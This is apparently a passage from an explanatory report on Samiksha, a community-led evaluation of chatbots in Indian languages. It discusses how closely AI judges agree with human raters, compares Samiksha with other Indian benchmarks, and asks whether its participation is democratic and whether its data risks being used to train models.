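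An AI judge's leaderboard can improve a lot even when its scores for individual answers agree only slightly better with people's. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on 405 answers from the pilot, using 40 judges that included several retrained versions of the same models. For Sarvam-M, Gemma and Aya, showing examples raised the average correlation with people's scores from 0.08 to 0.12. A retrained Sarvam-M that also saw human-rated examples did best, at 0.184. OpenAI's newer, more advanced GPT-5.5 reached only 0.123. Retraining mainly made the judges use more of the scale, without making them much better at telling which answers people would mark down.

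### Where judges do better

Mukherjee and colleagues also reanalysed Pariksha's data, which has three separate human ratings for each answer and so allows the comparison that the pilot's data doesn't.

| Average correlation | Language quality | Hallucination | Task quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two people | 0.357 | 0.364 | 0.474 |
| Between two AI judges | 0.356 | 0.349 | 0.530 |
| Between a judge and a person | 0.207 | 0.239 | 0.418 |

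On language quality and hallucination (made-up information), the AI judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. They came closer to people on task quality, which the researchers treat as the one measure with a checkable answer. The researchers estimated that averaging the scores of two such judges would match a single human rater on task quality, but that no number of judges would be enough on the other two measures. Agreement among Samiksha's four judges is therefore not evidence that they are right.

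Other recent studies also found good agreement between AI judges and people on narrow questions. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), an AI judge decided only whether a model had refused a request or complied with it. Native speakers confirmed its label in 95.6% of Hindi cases and 92.8% of Tamil cases, although they could see the label before deciding, which may have raised agreement. In Telugu they confirmed only 78.8%, yet a second AI judge agreed with the first 93.9% of the time on a larger Telugu sample, so comparing the two judges would not have revealed the problem. In *Script Gap* (2025), a judge assessed whether a medical model had understood a patient's message in romanised text. It agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time, though on only 20 messages per language.

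An AI judge that works in English may still fail in an Indian language. *BabelJudge* (2026) padded answers with redundant text and measured how easily this swayed a judge. The judge's susceptibility score was 0.075 in English and 0.250 in Hindi. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI judges in several languages or in languages with few digital resources. It found that researchers tended to trust AI judges too much and often relied on a single one.

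### How the researchers would use them

Both Samiksha papers conclude that AI judges can't replace human evaluators, but they recommend different uses for the judges. After the pilot, Hamna and colleagues suggested letting judges rank models and sort answers in bulk, with people checking the most important or risky decisions. After the main study, Bhat and colleagues recommended relying on people for overall quality and using judges to find specific types of error. They also warned against using judges to train models unless the judges are calibrated against human ratings and monitored for drift. Sitaram's *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation* advises using AI judges sparingly and only after measuring their agreement with people. Her slides describe a tool in development, Samiksha-Agent, that would choose the best judging method from many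 tuned models.

The later advice is better supported, given how far the main study's rankings diverged. But "specific types of error" is too broad. The four judges disagreed with each other most about content and language, the two measures made up of lists of errors. A judge could probably catch an answer in the wrong script or one that cites Bangladeshi labour law to someone in India. For awkward phrasing or missing practical detail, the evidence so far favours asking a native speaker.

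## How does Samiksha fit CIP's wider work, and who uses it?

CIP gives two reasons for community evaluation. The first is that users are the first to notice when a chatbot misreads their language or circumstances, so they know things that distant developers don't. CIP also thinks that a small group of institutions should not have the sole power to define good performance. Samiksha could draw on users' knowledge without giving them any of that power, so evidence that it uses their knowledge would not show that it shares power with them.

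In its January 2026 post, the Collective Intelligence Project returns to the woman who wants to be safe from her husband without sending him to jail. She writes in a mixture of Hindi and English, and the chatbot replies in English that the law lets her complain to a Protection Officer or apply to a magistrate. CIP calls this reply technically correct but says it ignores her dilemma. It suggests two better replies, both in her mixture of languages. In one, the chatbot asks whether she would like to speak to a counsellor first and gives the number of a confidential women's helpline. In the other, it explains that a court can order her husband not to harm her, and that this is different from sending him to jail.

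The reply about the court order is kinder and more useful, but it omits that breaching such an order is a crime under India's Protection of Women from Domestic Violence Act, punishable by up to a year in prison. A woman whose main worry is jail needs to know that, and a community evaluator without legal training might not notice the omission. CIP wrote this example as an illustration, and it makes a good case for involving legal experts as well as ordinary users.

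An evaluator using Samiksha's scoring rubric could mark the original reply as incomplete or untrustworthy, but not as cold or written in the wrong language. The reply might get full marks for local knowledge because it cites Indian law. A side-by-side comparison would work better because the evaluator could prefer the kinder answer without naming a fault.

### CIP's other projects

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) works with international non-profits, local experts and AI companies on regional benchmarks, including Samiksha. CIP also asks the public about AI through other projects.

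In Collective Constitutional AI (2023), CIP and the AI company Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own. The researchers turned the popular rules into a constitution, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on it. CIP also runs Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys about people's hopes and fears for AI, and Weval, an open platform where anyone can publish a test for language models. AI judges score the models' answers.

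| Project | Who sets the questions | Who judges | What the result feeds into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | CIP and Anthropic, with proposals from participants | Participants, by voting | An experimental model and one principle for Claude |
| Global Dialogues | CIP | Survey participants | Reports and public data |
| Weval | Whoever writes the test | AI judges, using the writer's criteria | Public scores |
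| Samiksha | Paid native speakers, on topics from CSOs | Paid native speakers and AI judges | Leaderboards and research papers |

Samiksha's participants have more say over the questions than Global Dialogues survey respondents, but less say over the criteria than people who write Weval tests. Collective Constitutional AI has the clearest link to a commercial product. In 2024 Anthropic added one of its principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its chatbot, Claude.

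### Documented uses

When Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office in early 2026, it announced that it was working with Karya and CIP on evaluations in areas such as agriculture and law. The evaluations draw on experts from Indian non-profits, including Digital Green, which works with farmers, and Adalat AI, which works on access to the courts. Karya also says the project is under way, with input from communities and experts.

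This may fill a gap in Samiksha. Sitaram's slides list agriculture and culture as Samiksha domains, alongside the four that the main study covered.

CIP said in January that it would launch benchmarks with Anthropic at the India AI Impact Summit the following month. Anthropic's announcement describes evaluations still in development and contains no results. The company says the work will inform future models and that it plans to publish the evaluations. It also reports that its models have improved in Indian languages, but it credits a separate effort to collect better training data in ten of them, so the improvement is not evidence that Samiksha has changed a model.

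Adalat AI also runs a legal helpline built on Claude, with Anthropic's support. It should therefore know well where Claude fails, but it also depends on Anthropic, whose model it is helping to test.

The best-documented reuse of Samiksha's method is in a study of training data. In *UPDESH*, Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025) created 9.5 million training examples in 13 Indian languages and English, partly by translation and partly by having a model write new text based on Wikipedia. They trained versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 model on this and other datasets. To find out which version gave the most useful answers to everyday questions, they repeated Samiksha's collection process, gathering 4,399 questions in 11 languages and the same four domains.

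OpenAI's GPT-4o then chose between answers from seven versions in 91,982 comparisons, almost all of the 92,379 possible (21 pairs of models × 4,399). A version trained on UPDESH came first with an Elo rating of 1,696, ahead of one trained on IndicAlign, an older Indian dataset, at 1,659. That lead is small. Under the standard Elo formula, GPT-4o would prefer the UPDESH version's answer to the IndicAlign version's about 55% of the time.

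The version trained only on UPDESH's translated reasoning tasks has a higher rating than the one trained only on its newly generated text (1,537 against 1,483), even though it won fewer comparisons (46% against 52%) and lost more. Each version took part in 26,400 comparisons, against the other and the same five remaining versions. The mismatch is probably because Chitale and colleagues updated the ratings after each comparison, which makes the final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons.

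More seriously, Chitale and colleagues copied Samiksha's way of collecting questions but left out the community's judgment. In the Samiksha pilot, GPT-4o's scores had correlated only weakly with people's scores. When Chitale's team compared GPT-4o's ratings of their training data with native speakers' ratings, the two agreed only 45–60% of the time on fluency and on whether a character stayed consistent. The team leaves human evaluation of the 4,399 questions to future work. The study also isn't an independent use of Samiksha's method, because Sitaram and Manan Uppadhyay worked on both projects.

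The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) says that Sri Lanka ran a small version of the process and found major gaps in how models perform there, and that Brazil and Uganda are interested. It doesn't name the organisations involved, or say how many questions the Sri Lankan version used or how the models scored. CIP also mentions encouraging signals from AI companies, but gives no example of a model that changed as a result.

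Karya may be able to help with further versions, since it reports that other organisations already use its platform in Kenya and Ethiopia and that it has run a pilot in Bangladesh. A Bangladeshi version of Samiksha would be especially informative because some models gave Indian users Bangladeshi answers, which might score well in Bangladesh.

### Who has authority in other Indian evaluations

| | IndQA | Indic LLM-Arena | Samiksha |
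|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the questions | 261 experts | Anyone who uses the site | Paid native speakers |
| Who defines a good answer | Experts, for each question | Each voter | Researchers, with advice from CSOs |
| Who judges | An AI grader | The person who asked | Paid native speakers and AI judges |
| Who runs it | OpenAI | AI4Bharat | Karya, Microsoft Research India and CIP |

IndQA contains 2,278 questions, each with an ideal answer and a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. If an answer meets criteria worth 7 points out of 10, it scores 70%. Scoring this way can expose an answer that is wrong or leaves out something essential but sounds convincing enough that Samiksha's evaluators might trust it. OpenAI can also test each new model without recruiting more people.

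But IndQA is a poor guide to how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed to answer acceptably. OpenAI acknowledges that this may put its own models at a disadvantage against others. Health and finance are not among the ten subject areas, and experts' criteria can't show whether a pensioner would understand the answer. Samiksha is better at finding replies that are correct but too long, full of jargon or useless where the user lives.

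On Indic LLM-Arena, a user types or speaks a question in any language or mixture of languages, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Some users will need the answer, so the site is more likely than Samiksha to collect urgent, vague or unexpected questions. AI4Bharat ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry method, which fits all the votes at once and so avoids the order problem in UPDESH.

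The weakness of a voting site is that its voters are self-selected. A language or subject that few of them care about will get little attention, and a vote doesn't record what was wrong with the losing answer. Samiksha sets quotas for each language and subject, puts the same questions to every model and asks evaluators to mark specific faults, so it can show that a model writes poor Gujarati even if few Gujarati speakers would have visited a voting site.

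None of the three is fully independent of AI companies. Google Cloud supports Indic LLM-Arena, and Microsoft helps run Samiksha, which tested Microsoft's own Phi-4. Karya's partners include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. There is no sign that these ties biased Samiksha's results. GPT-5, which Microsoft sells through its cloud service, came last in the human standalone scores.

### Is Samiksha democratic?

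Whether Samiksha is democratic depends on what the word means. CIP writes in its January post that "Democracy means pluralism", and Samiksha does well by that standard because its questions come from people writing separately in 11 languages. Watts and colleagues called Pariksha "inclusive and democratic" on the grounds that its workers represented the average Indian. It is harder to assess whether Samiksha represents Indians, since the main study doesn't describe the people who wrote the questions.

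If democracy means that people control the decisions, Samiksha is mostly a consultation. CSOs suggest topics and qualities of a good answer, and data workers write the questions and judge the replies. The partners choose the models, write the final rubric and decide what to publish. For example, the CSOs wanted chatbots that ask questions before advising, but this changed neither the single-reply format nor the rubric. Neither Samiksha paper describes a way for participants to overrule the researchers on such points.

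Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, warn that organisations can co-opt participation for their own ends or confuse it with other activities, and ask who benefits most. One of their case studies is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that collected speech recordings from its own community to build language technology and kept control of the data. Samiksha's data workers have no comparable control over their questions. They earn money from the work, but Indian chatbot users benefit only if developers or organisations act on the results.

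Bhat and colleagues cite the same paper to support "bottom-up" participation, in which people help "shape the parameters of their own involvement". They contrast this with "top-down" crowdsourcing, where a company recruits workers, sets the terms and decides which submissions are acceptable. By their definitions, Samiksha falls between the two. Karya recruited the workers, who did not design the task, and language experts could reject their questions. But the workers decided what to ask within each topic, which is more freedom than most crowdsourced work allows.

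The partners defend their approach on practical grounds. CSOs have little time, and community members often lack both the opportunity and the incentive to take part in an evaluation. Short interviews combined with paid work can reach far more people than asking everyone to help run the study. The main study did not take up the pilot paper's proposal to pay CSOs. Bhat and colleagues now plan in-person workshops that bring experts and community members together. They want future sessions to use the experts' preferred languages and include more non-English answers.

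These plans would improve the advice the partners receive, but the partners would still make all the decisions. A modest step would be to let CSOs approve the rubric before scoring starts, or choose some of the models. CSOs that run their own chatbots have a direct interest in which models Samiksha tests.

### Public data and the risk of training on it

The two Samiksha papers include sample questions and overall results. It is unclear whether the partners have released the full set of questions or the individual ratings. Pariksha was more open. In her slides, Sitaram describes all its results as open-sourced, but she also advises against releasing a benchmark if people will use its results for important decisions, because models may learn from anything on the web. Anthropic, by contrast, plans to publish its agriculture and law evaluations.

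Samiksha has so far left out closed models such as Claude and Gemini because of concerns that its questions could leak. The one exception is GPT-5, which received the questions through Microsoft's cloud service.

A leak would probably damage Samiksha less than an exam benchmark, because it has no reference answers for a model to memorise. The rated answers would be more useful to a developer, who could use them to train a model to give the kind of reply these evaluators prefer. Indian users might get better answers, but Samiksha's results would no longer show whether the model had improved in general or had only learned what the evaluators prefer.

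Outsiders could do much of the checking without seeing the questions. The partners could publish every rating with its model, language and subject, using codes to stand for the question and the evaluator. Other researchers could then calculate the agreement rates and margins of error that the main study lacks, and look for the cause of GPT-5's contrasting ranks. Outsiders would need to read some of the questions to judge whether they are realistic, so the partners could release a random sample and keep the rest for future tests.
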